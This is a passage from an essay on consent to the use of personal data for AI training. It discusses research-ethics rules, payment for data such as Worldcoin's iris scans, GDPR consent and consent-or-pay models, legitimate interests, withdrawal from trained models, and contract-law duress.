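- that nobody will tell them about particular studies, some of which they might have refused, unless the researchers plan to do so
- that they may not receive medically relevant results, and whom to contact with questions or after a harm

If the material is tissue or blood, researchers must also tell people, when appropriate, whether it may be used for commercial profit and whether they will share in that profit.

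Few terms of service describe later uses of data well enough for a reasonable person to expect them. A clause that permits a company to use content "to improve our services" does not lead people to expect a general-purpose model that strangers can download and adapt. Even fewer terms admit that people might have refused some of the later uses, though developers could easily include this. A company that collects voice recordings could state that it doesn't yet know which products it will build, and that some users would object to some of them.

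OHRP's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble* explain that, when appropriate, researchers should tell people that withdrawal may not be feasible once identifying details are removed, because their data may no longer be traceable. Researchers who promise to let people withdraw should leave the identifiers in place so that they can keep that promise. Similarly, before offering a right to withdraw, an AI developer should record which user supplied each item and organise training so that removal is possible. Otherwise, it should tell users plainly that their data will stay in the model after training.

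### When someone has already refused

A review board can waive consent altogether if a study meets five conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life or a routine examination. It must be impracticable without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable material, without the identifying details. The waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and researchers must give them relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

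If a person has refused a researcher's request for broad consent, the board may not waive consent for storing that person's identifiable data or using it in later research, even when the study meets all five conditions. Some commenters on the draft opposed this rule, pointing out that boards may not know why someone declined to sign and that one refusal could block a very wide range of studies. OHRP reports that regulators accepted both points but kept the rule because they did not want anyone to override a person's refusal.

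Their choice separates people who have not answered from people who have refused. When nobody has asked, a board can at least suppose that most people would not mind a low-risk study, but it cannot suppose this about someone who has objected. The second premise of the argument from consent is that the person consented. A missing answer leaves that premise unsupported, while a refusal shows that it is false.

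Applied to AI training, the rule would stop a developer from asking for consent and then, after a refusal, using the same data on another ground. Suppose a social network asks its users to allow training, and 30 percent decline. A year later it announces that it will rely on its legitimate interests instead and trains on everyone's posts. This may be lawful where the company operates, but no review board could approve the equivalent in American medical research. Under the rule, the company would have to keep a lasting record of who refused, honor those refusals through every change of terms, and leave those people's identifiable data out of later training sets. A review board, which is supposed to have no stake in the outcome, would also judge the company's reasons for using the data. Companies usually make that judgment themselves, at least at first, when they weigh their interests against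 their users'.

One objection is that the rule rewards researchers for not asking. A hospital that never seeks broad consent can apply for a waiver covering all its patients, while a hospital that asks must leave out everyone who refuses. It must also keep track of who refused, and the University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* guidance says its board does not plan to use broad consent because of this requirement. An AI developer under the same rule would have a motive to claim legitimate interests or fair use from the start instead of asking for consent.

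That is a serious problem, but it is a better reason to make waivers harder to get than to override refusals. Regulators could remove the incentive by requiring researchers to ask for consent whenever doing so is practicable. Asking is nearly always practicable for an online service, since the company already sends its users notices and can record their answers at almost no expense. A developer that claimed otherwise would have to explain how it manages to notify users of new terms.

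The protection also covers only identifiable data. The Common Rule does not require consent for research on data without identifying details, so a board has no requirement to waive. The regulation's wording apparently allows a researcher to remove the identifying details from a refuser's records and use them anyway. A developer that adopted the refusal rule as its own standard would have to decide whether a refusal also covers data with those details removed, as users who switch off training probably think it does.

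### The training these rules do not reach

None of this binds most AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes a policy for research that federal agencies support, and a company training a model with its own money is not doing such research. When regulators revised the rule in 2017, they dropped even a proposal to extend it to clinical trials that no federal rules covered.

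The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) limits "research" to systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A laboratory that trains a model to publish what it learns fits this description, but a company that trains one to sell subscriptions may not, even if both use the same data and code.

A "human subject" is a living person whom a researcher interacts with, or whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains or uses. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. A medical record is private in this sense, and most conversations with a chatbot would be too, but a public blog post is not. MRDC, the US Army's medical research command, reproduces a list of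 exemptions that covers later research on identifiable information if the information is publicly available, or if investigators record it so that nobody can readily identify the people it describes, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them.

Whether people count as human subjects depends heavily on how researchers get their data. Suppose a university team with a federal grant builds a chatbot and studies what volunteers type into it. The volunteers are human subjects because the team interacts with them, and according to OHRP (2018) they remain so even if the team replaces their names with codes. If another team downloads the same conversations without names and cannot readily work out who wrote them, it has no human subjects, even though the volunteers have the same interest in what happens to their words.

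Removing names also protects people less than it once did. A long conversation about someone's divorce, job and town can identify them without a name, and AI makes it easier to match the conversation to the person. Federal agencies must therefore re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed two questions for policymakers: whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI, and whether it should apply to such work at all. HHS's most recent amendments, in October 2024, addressed neither question. According to OHRP's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024), they were non-substantive changes to the parts that protect particular groups.

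A developer that falls outside the Common Rule may still owe something to the people in its data. Regulators based the rule's scope on public funding and identifiability partly to keep research manageable, and a person can have a moral complaint whether or not the rule applies. AI developers can choose to adopt the rule as a standard for training.

### Can a payment be coercive?

Developers sometimes pay for data. Under the Belmont definitions, such payment is not coercive, because coercion requires a threat, and Wertheimer's moral baseline gives the same answer. On this view, people who distrust the practice are mistaken if they call the payment coercive, and an ethics committee that does so because the payment is large has confused a tempting offer with a threat.

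The philosophers Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett think the committees' concern has a real basis. They distinguish two kinds of coercion. One undermines consent, and they agree that offers of payment do not normally do this. The other, which they call coercion as subjection, sets back a person's interests by subjecting them to someone else's will. An unemployed person with rent due may have no real alternative to joining a study, and so may have to do what the sponsor wants. Their consent can be valid even though something about their situation is bad.

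Both sides can therefore accept that the researcher who pays this person usually does not wrong them by going ahead. They disagree about whether anything about the arrangement is still regrettable. If so, cutting the payment is an odd response, because it leaves the person just as dependent and poorer. Higher pay or better alternatives would help them more. The same is true for people who label data or record their voices for AI companies because they have no other work.

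Undue influence is the more plausible worry. According to Appelbaum and colleagues, most commentators consider an offer undue if it leads people to ignore or undervalue the risks. It is not enough that the money changed someone's mind. OHRP used to advise against paying so much that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It deleted that sentence in 2013, explaining that payment may include compensation for risk and that wanting the money can be an acceptable motive. It still advises review boards to watch for payments that distort people's judgement of risk and to have researchers pay in instalments, so that people don't stay in a long study only to collect a sum at the end.

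Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 88 participants in clinical trials, and some of their cases show how hard the test is to apply. A 42-year-old unemployed man in a study of treatment for opiate abuse ranked the $500 he would receive over a year as his most important reason for joining. The medication sometimes gave him rashes, and the money helped make them worth tolerating. But he also joined for help with his addiction, the free treatment and the clinic's good reputation. He seems to have understood the risk and judged it worth taking.

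Experiments mostly suggest that payment does not distort people's judgment of risk. In two studies that Appelbaum and colleagues review, pharmacy students and patients at a hypertension clinic considered hypothetical trials with different payments and risks. Both payment and risk affected their willingness to join, but larger payments did not make the risks seem smaller. In a third study, members of a jury pool imagined being offered $500 to join a drug study. Most thought the money would influence other people but not themselves, which suggests why ethics committees may overestimate the danger of undue influence.

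People may respond differently to real payments than to hypothetical ones. One group of researchers paid people with substance abuse problems between $10 and $160 to return for follow-up appointments. Higher payments improved attendance, and the researchers found no evidence of undue influence. In 2021, a team led by the physician Scott Halpern reported a stronger test, in which they randomly varied the payment for joining two real trials. In a trial on quitting smoking, enrolment rose from about 22 percent without payment to 36 percent at $200 and 47 percent at $500. In a trial on walking, payments of up to $300 made no clear difference. The team found no sign in either trial that money weakened the effect of perceived risk on people's decisions.

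These studies are reassuring about payments of a few hundred dollars for fairly modest risks, but they do not show what effect $10,000 would have. They also found that the pharmacy students were less willing, when payments were higher, to tell investigators about activities that might exclude them from the study. A company that pays well for personal data should therefore expect some people to invent it.

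The evidence applies only partly to AI training, because it concerns people who knew the risks. A drug trial can give participants a list of known side effects, such as rashes, but someone who sells an hour of recorded speech can't get a comparable list, because nobody knows which systems the recording will help to build. This lack of information weakens their consent even if payment does not distort their view of the risk, and changing the price will not fix that problem.

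### Tokens for iris scans

World, formerly called Worldcoin, is a practical test of these distinctions. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and uses the pattern to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. In many countries it gave people cryptocurrency for taking part. When large crowds queued for scans in Nairobi in 2023, the tokens on offer were worth about $50, a substantial sum for many of those in line.

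In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled against the company in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. The court found that the company had collected biometric data without first completing an adequate data protection impact assessment, a study of risks required by Kenyan law, and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. It ordered the company to stop and to delete the data within seven days, supervised by the country's data commissioner.

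Brazil's data protection authority had issued a narrower order in January 2025. It barred the company from offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for iris scans in Brazil, but did not ban the scans themselves. Brazilian law requires consent to the use of sensitive data to be free, informed and specific, and the authority reasoned that payment could interfere with a free decision, especially for people who were vulnerable and in need. It also took into account that people could not have their data deleted or effectively withdraw their consent. In March it rejected the company's appeal and threatened a daily fine if the payments resumed. Later in 2025, the Philippine privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing data, also objecting to the effect of payment on consent.

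All three decisions rest on data protection law, so they settle what was lawful in those countries, not whether the company wronged the people it scanned. Wertheimer's followers have a good moral objection to the Brazilian order: a poor person who thinks $50 is a fair price for a scan is worse off when a regulator forbids the payment, and no one threatened them. The regulators did not need evidence that the tokens made people underestimate the risk, but the order could prevent harm only if many people were making a mistake that the money encouraged.

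There is a fair case that they were. An iris pattern lasts for life, so someone whose data leak cannot replace it like a password, and few people queuing for a scan could judge how likely a leak was. The Belmont Report also warns against choosing research subjects for their "easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" rather than for reasons connected with the study. A company that wants to register every human being has to scan poor people too, but it should be able to show that it did not start with them because they would agree for little money.

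If most Brazilians lost interest in the Orb once the tokens stopped, that would show that the money had caused their consent, but not that the consent was invalid. People may reasonably do for money what they would not do for nothing, which is why OHRP deleted its sentence in 2013. The more serious complaint is that the company paid people to make an irreversible decision before they were in a position to judge it.

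## Privacy law: when consent is "freely given"

Brazil's regulator objected to World's payments because Brazilian law requires consent to be free. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has a very similar requirement, and European courts and regulators have argued at length about what "free" means. Under the GDPR, organisations need one of six legal bases, such as consent, to process personal data, and processing includes storing the data and training AI on them. European lawyers call consent "valid" when it meets the regulation's conditions, meaning only that it makes the processing lawful.

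### The conditions for consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes therefore don't count. Consent is specific if the person agrees to particular stated purposes. For consent to be informed, the person must know at least which organisation wants the data and why.

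"Freely given" is the most disputed condition for valid consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* reproduces recital 42, which helps courts interpret the GDPR's articles. Under this recital, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) applies this test along with three other criteria: the balance of power, whether the service is conditional on consent, and whether people can consent to each purpose separately. A company can meet one criterion and still fail another.

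Detriment in European privacy law is broader than the illegitimate penalties in Dougherty's Complaint Principle, or the loss of "otherwise entitled" benefits in the Common Rule. The EDPB counts exclusion from a service that people rely on for work or friendship as a possible detriment, whether or not they had a right to it. The threat in Boycott, which Dougherty thinks leaves the club owner's consent valid, could therefore be a detriment.

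Under Recital 43, consent should not be a legal ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, especially if the organisation is a public authority. The EDPB allows exceptions if the organisation can prove that refusing has no adverse consequences at all. A company can have too much power over its users without being dominant under competition law. The most important factor is whether users see any realistic alternative.

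Conditionality means making a service depend on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. A map app needs a user's location to give directions, but it doesn't need to keep a record of every journey for training a model. Article 7(4) requires courts to take "utmost account" of such conditions, and DPO Centre's *Recital 43* gives the recital's stronger wording, which presumes that consent obtained this way is not free. Neither passage bans the practice outright, so companies can still argue that the consent was free.

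Article 7(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented, and the EU Court of Justice has held that the company must also prove the consent was free. A developer with no records may therefore be processing data unlawfully even if every user was happy to contribute. Those users' consent could still be morally valid, because its moral effect doesn't depend on what the developer can prove.

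### Consent or pay

The leading European case on conditionality concerns advertising. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from combining data about its users from different sources without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023) the Court of Justice gave little support to Meta's argument that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The court also held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

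The court decided that a dominant company can still obtain lawful consent, though dominance is an important factor. Users must be free to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta let European users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a version without ads, which was €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone.

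In April 2024 the EDPB concluded that large online platforms will usually fail to obtain lawful consent if users can only choose between consenting to behavioural advertising and paying a fee. It was concerned about people who would lose contact with friends, miss job openings or be shut out of public debate if they left. A creator who leaves could also lose a portfolio and an audience built up over years. The EDPB urged particular caution about companies that attracted users with a free service and introduced the choice later, when leaving had become difficult.

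Meta could not satisfy the EDPB on conditionality by arguing that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere, because users' freedom would then depend on what competitors offered. The EDPB recommends a free third option with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as ads chosen by the topic of the page. Companies don't have to offer this, but regulators will give great weight to whether they do. Any fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents people from refusing.

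The EDPB accepts that companies needn't provide free services, so a platform could lawfully charge everyone. Users who cannot pay would then lose access, though they might have preferred to accept the ads. Wertheimer's followers could make the same objection here as to Brazil's ban on tokens. The EDPB answers that data protection is a fundamental right and should not become a premium feature for the well-off. That is a good reason for a public rule, but it doesn't establish that Meta wronged any user who thought the exchange was fair.

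The EDPB's opinions do not bind companies, so in 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to this one. The European Commission had stronger powers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers very large platforms known as gatekeepers. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must get consent before combining personal data across services, and must offer an equivalent but less personalised version to people who refuse. *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (SCL, 2025) reports that the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because its 2023 model did not offer that version. In July 2025 Meta asked the General Court to annul the decision, and *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* (Gupta, 2025) lists no ruling as of October 2026.

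By then Meta had changed the model. Since November 2024 it had offered a free version with less personalised ads, and it revised the choice again in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) welcomed the second revision in advance, but promised to gather evidence on how it worked. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected that users see the less personalised option only after a first screen that asks whether they want ads at all. It also objected that people who choose this option get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing, although lacking someone's data doesn't force a company to interrupt them. BEUC campaigns for consumers and could only infer which option Meta had preselected for most people, but anyone who goes through the screens can check its point about the ad breaks.

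### "Pay, or let us train on your chats"

In *Giving yourself away for training?*, Amaxopoulou asks whether the same reasoning applies when a generative AI company offers a paid version with more privacy and a free one that trains on users' data. The EDPB limited its opinion to behavioural advertising on large platforms, but the four criteria come from the GDPR itself, so regulators could also apply them to a chatbot.

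The company's biggest problem is that it makes the service conditional on consent to training. A chatbot can answer a question without anyone later training on it, so training is not necessary for the service. Training may be necessary to improve the company's models, but the user has contracted for answers from the current one. The EDPB also treats developing and improving a service as purposes distinct from providing it, which people should be able to refuse separately.

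The company has a stronger case than Meta that users can refuse without detriment. People join a social network because their friends are there, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's terms can switch to another without persuading anyone else to move. But a chatbot may hold years of conversations and have learned its user's preferences, so an established user may lose a lot by refusing, even though a new one loses little.

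The company can also argue that free users should contribute something because every answer uses computing power. It could get that contribution without training data, for instance by showing ads based on the current question. Setting a lower daily message limit for people who refuse would be riskier. The EDPB accepts a difference between the versions if it results directly from not having the data, and a lower message limit does not.

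Google has shown that a company can offer a free service without requiring people to let it use their data to improve its products. In 2025, its terms for developers using its Gemini models allowed it to use what people submitted to the free service for this purpose, but not what they submitted to the paid one. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, it applied the paid service's terms on data use to the free service too.

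Withdrawal is another obstacle, because people can stop personalised ads the next day but can't easily take their data out of a trained model. Giving established users of a leading chatbot a plain choice between paying and allowing training on their data will therefore probably fail the GDPR test. A small provider with many competitors, a modest fee and new customers has a reasonable chance of passing. Even if a regulator disagrees, the consent of that provider's customers may be morally valid for the same reason as in Boycott.

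### Employees

Employees depend on their employer for their income, so European regulators presume that their consent is not free. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers employee consent problematic because of the natural imbalance of power in employment. The presumption has exceptions. In the EDPB's example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent, and those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming and face no other consequences. Under German law, courts must also consider whether the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, or whether both sides want the same thing.

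AI companies have begun to collect data from their own staff. According to press reports in 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked workers to film their facial expressions and conversations to train its systems, including its animated companions. It also asked them to sign releases granting it perpetual rights over their faces and voices. Some refused, but the company reportedly told staff later that providing such data was a job requirement.

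These events took place in the United States. In Europe, the first request might have resembled the film crew example, provided that nobody was penalized for declining. Making the recordings a job requirement would have ruled out any claim that consent was freely given. Many of the workers were "AI tutors", whom the company employed to produce training data, so it could argue that recording was part of their job. That argument is stronger for the conversations they recorded as examples than for their faces, which remain theirs after they leave the company. A permanent right to use someone's face goes far beyond what an employer needs in order to pay them for a day's work.

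### Why many developers do not ask

Most European developers avoid these difficulties by relying on legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent after a balancing test. IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent* explains that the GDPR doesn't rank its legal bases, so this option is not legally inferior to consent. Developers have little choice with scraped web pages, since they usually cannot identify or contact the millions of people mentioned. They could ask their own users for consent, but they would have to prove that each person gave it, and some would refuse.

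The EDPB accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, require that the developer have a legitimate interest, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. Fox Rothschild's *How legitimate is your interest when it comes to developing AI models* (2024) gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. To show necessity, a developer has to consider whether it could manage with less personal data, or none.

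The balancing is less predictable. It depends on what people could reasonably expect and on how the developer reduces the risks. The EDPB suggests leaving out sensitive sources, skipping websites that oppose scraping, removing names and making it easier for people to object. The developer does the balancing itself, and a regulator or court may check it later.

The first large test involved Meta, which told European users in 2024 that it would train AI on what adults had posted publicly. It paused the plan after the Irish regulator intervened, then announced that it would start on 27 May 2025. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused on 23 May. After the brief review that urgent proceedings allow, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would work as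 well. The posts were already public, Meta had informed users, and they could object or make their posts private.

Meta could rely on legitimate interests for training, although the Court of Justice had refused this for advertising. The best explanation for the difference is that personalised advertising uses a person's data to build a profile of that person, while training uses the same data to find patterns across millions of people. This is convincing for public posts, but it would be much less convincing for private conversations, which the Cologne ruling did not cover, because people who confide in a chatbot may not expect a company to reuse their words for any purpose.

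The consumer association also argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram without the consent that the DMA requires. The court disagreed, because Meta was not linking one person's data across the two services. In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines that are closer to the association's position. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, gatekeepers would need separate consent to combine user data across services, including for AI training, and could not rely on legitimate interests instead.

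EU governments are considering whether to name legitimate interests in the GDPR as a legal basis for AI. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, with safeguards such as an unconditional right to object. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments' draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the new article. But the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position on 21 October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it restores a provision allowing companies to develop and operate AI on this basis without consent.

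In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and a massive loophole. That overstates its effect, because developers already rely on legitimate interests, though with some legal doubt, as KIberblick notes. But noyb is right that removing the doubt would make it harder to challenge developers. The change is not yet law. Parliament expects to adopt its position around February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a final text.

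### Changing the basis after a refusal

If a user refuses consent, or a court later finds that the user's consent was not freely given, the company may still want to use the data on the ground of legitimate interests.

The EDPB has long held that a company must choose its legal basis before it starts processing data, and cannot fall back on legitimate interests if the consent it obtained turns out to be defective. This is partly because the GDPR requires companies to tell people the legal basis when they collect the data, and people who read that a company relies on consent will believe that the decision is theirs. However, the Court of Justice observed in *Bundeskartellamt* that processing without free consent is still lawful if it meets the conditions of another basis. The two positions are compatible if a company may rely on another basis for future processing, after telling people and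 carrying out the balancing test, but may not use it to justify earlier processing.

Meta has changed its legal basis for personalised advertising more than once. It relied on its contract with users until regulators rejected that, moved to legitimate interests in April 2023, and turned to consent in November 2023 after losing in court. Each change gave users more control, but a change from consent to legitimate interests would take control away.

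Switching from consent to legitimate interests would also be hard to justify to users who had refused. People's reasonable expectations count in the balancing test, and someone who has just clicked "no" can reasonably expect the company not to train on their data. A developer that switched would therefore do best to treat every refusal as an objection. The GDPR leaves this to judgement, so it protects people who refuse less firmly than the Common Rule does, though the Common Rule covers a far narrower range of projects.

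### Withdrawal and the trained model

Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. People need not give a reason for withdrawing, whereas those who object to processing based on legitimate interests must normally point to their particular situation. In practice the difference can be small. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes users who filled in a form asking for their reasons and then had their objections approved by Meta by email.

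When someone withdraws consent, the developer's duties depend on how far AI training has got. If the developer has not yet trained on the data, it must leave them out. If it still holds them in a dataset, it must normally erase them on request, unless another legal ground allows it to keep them. The case is harder if it has already trained a model on the data.

If the finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the weights, and withdrawing consent does not affect them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data. The EDPB rejected this general conclusion later that year. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators should judge each model separately, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better, since models sometimes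 reproduce their training texts word for word.

If personal data remain in a model's weights, a company that keeps the model is still storing them, and it needs another legal basis once someone withdraws consent. In principle it might have to remove the data, but *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines acknowledge that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) calls the right to object largely theoretical at that point, and the same is true of the right to withdraw consent.

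Regulators have more power when the training was unlawful from the start. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB accepted that they may order a company to erase the dataset or, in serious cases, the model itself. One person withdrawing consent is unlikely to lead to such an order, because the earlier training remains lawful. If a developer promises users that they can "withdraw at any time" without mentioning this limit, the users' consent may not have been informed, in which case it was defective from the start.

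### India and the United States

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lists "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and some employment purposes, instead of allowing a general basis of legitimate interests. Other uses require consent that is free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. The law also limits consent to the data needed for the stated purpose. In the law's example, a user agrees to give a telemedicine app access to their phone contacts, but the consent doesn't cover the contacts because the app doesn't need them to provide medical advice.

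An Indian company that wants to train on its customers' conversations therefore can't decide for itself that its interests outweigh theirs. But the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer can scrape an Indian blogger's posts without consent or any other basis. Indian law gives people more control over their chats than European law does, but less over their public posts. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties.

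The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It mainly considers whether a company broke its promises or harmed consumers, and rarely whether they consented freely. In 2024, FTC staff warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive. A company that openly made the same demand from the start would be much safer legally.

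The FTC's remedies can nevertheless go further than withdrawal under the GDPR, which rarely gets a model deleted if the consent was lawful. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users it was on by default, and they could not turn it off. The company used some of their photos to develop the technology. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It had to delete the models because it had obtained the photos deceptively.

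State laws fill some of the gaps. California defines consent in almost the same words as the GDPR and excludes agreement to general terms of use. But its best-known privacy right, the right to opt out, covers the sale and sharing of data, so it does not ordinarily stop a company from training its own model on its own users' chats. California also lets businesses charge different prices to people who exercise their privacy rights, if the difference reasonably reflects the value of the data. Requiring users to either pay or let the company train on their chats would therefore be more likely to be lawful there than in Europe. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, but this requirement does not let people refuse the training.

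The contrast with Europe is sharpest for employees. Illinois requires companies to obtain a written release before they collect face scans or voiceprints, and people can sue companies that don't. But the law expressly accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", a requirement that in Europe would normally mean the consent was not freely given.

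## Contract law: when agreement binds

An Illinois worker who reluctantly signs a release for face scans to keep a job has probably made a binding agreement. Contract law allows more pressure and inattention than the GDPR does. Its rules matter to AI developers because they often get permission to train on users' data through their terms of service, and may one day need a court to enforce those terms.

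### Outward assent

Under the objective theory of contract, courts decide whether people have made a contract from what they said and did, not from what they privately thought. Someone who signs a form or clicks "I agree" has assented if a reasonable observer would think so. This rule protects the other party, who cannot know the signer's thoughts and may already have spent money relying on the signature.

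The theory is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for enforcing contracts. As *Contract as Exchange* points out, most theories of contract begin with autonomy, the idea that courts respect people's choice to take on an obligation. But people cannot choose an obligation they have never heard of.

The conflict is sharpest for standard terms, which one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* (Boyack, 2026) traces how American law moved from early scepticism about such contracts to the American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts, an influential summary of the case law. Under the Restatement, standard terms bind consumers who agree to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. The business does not have to show that anyone read the terms, and hardly anyone does.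 *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy* (Kar and Yu, 2025) reports a study by Yannis Bakos and two colleagues, which found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

Unread terms can also license creative work, according to *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright*. A clause that permits AI training can therefore become part of a contract in the same way as a clause about refunds.

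### Economic duress

For centuries, English and American courts set agreements aside for duress only if someone had threatened death, injury or imprisonment. They later added threats to withhold goods, and in the twentieth century they developed a doctrine of economic duress. Under the usual American test, people who want to escape a contract must prove that:

- the other party made a threat or acted in some way to pressure them
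- the threat or act was wrongful
- it left them no reasonable alternative but to agree.

Duress requires that the other party caused the pressure, so hardship alone is not enough. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a family sought the return of a painting that their relatives had sold while fleeing persecution in Europe. The trial court accepted that the sellers were desperate but dismissed the claim because the buyers had not created the danger.

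Hard bargaining is not duress because it is not wrongful. A business may refuse to deal or name a high price, even when the other side needs the deal. In *Bennett v. Coors Brewing*, an employer offered severance pay to departing workers if they gave up their legal claims, and the court saw nothing improper in the exchange. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier threatened to stop delivering parts that its customer needed for a government contract unless the customer paid more. New York's highest court found duress. The supplier could have asked for the higher price before it signed the contract, but it made the threat after promising to deliver at the lower one.

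A threat to do something lawful can occasionally be wrongful too. American courts have refused to enforce a debt agreement that a creditor obtained by threatening to report the debtor for an unrelated crime. British judges have kept this category small. In *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021), an airline cut the ticket supply of a small travel agency that depended on it, as their contract allowed. It then offered a new contract on condition that the agency drop its claims for unpaid commission. The UK Supreme Court upheld the deal, partly because the airline genuinely believed that it owed nothing.

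A user who must accept AI training or lose an account is in much the same position as the travel agency. The company may normally close the account, and the user's dependence on it does not make the demand wrongful. A company that has promised to keep its users' photographs and then threatens to delete them unless the users agree to training looks more like the supplier in *Austin*.

Even those users might lose, because American courts treat suing, consulting a lawyer or finding another provider as reasonable alternatives. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to require that the victim had no reasonable alternative. In its example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would hurt the manufacturer about as much as missing its deadline. Refusing would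 be reasonable, but so would paying, and the supplier has exploited the emergency either way.

They use a distinction from Feinberg to explain the error. Coercive pressure is the harm of refusing minus the harm of complying, and it is enormous when a mugger demands money or a life. Coercive burden is the sum of the two harms. The manufacturer faces moderate pressure but a heavy burden, and the courts' test measures only the pressure. The example is less clear than they suggest, however, because a supplier that has made no promise about price may just be charging a high price in an emergency.

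Duress makes a contract voidable, so it binds until the wronged party chooses to set it aside. If it were void, the wrongdoer could also walk away, and the victim could not keep a deal that had turned out well. The victim can lose the right to set the contract aside. In *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded ten percent more for a tanker after the dollar lost value, and the buyer paid because it had already arranged to hire the ship out. The English court found economic duress but let the agreement stand because the buyer had taken delivery without protest and waited about eight months to claim.

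Users who dislike new training terms also often accept them, keep using the service and complain much later, if at all. They can argue that the pressure never stopped, because objecting would still have meant losing the account, but a court may treat a year of ordinary use as acceptance. Winning late would also help them less than it would have helped the shipping company, because a court can order an overpayment returned, but cancelling a licence does not remove anyone's messages from a trained model.

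### Whether the party applying pressure can claim the right

People under duress still make choices, as the nightclub owner does in Slander, although courts used to describe duress as depriving them of free will. Kiener and Patterson conclude that judges should focus less on the victim's state of mind and more on whether the party that applied the pressure is fit to claim the contractual right. They call this contextual disqualification and take the idea from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who argued that some wrongdoing makes a person unfit to acquire a right from the victim.

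Kiener and Patterson begin with what it means to claim a contractual right. A person who says "you owe me this" is making a demand as well as reporting a fact, and needs the standing to make it. In their view, people have that standing only if they got the agreement while treating the other party as someone able to make their own decisions. A person who coerces someone has denied them that status, and so cannot hold them to their word. Kiener and Patterson compare this to a police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing. The officer's conduct is reason enough to exclude the confession, whatever the suspect's state of mind.

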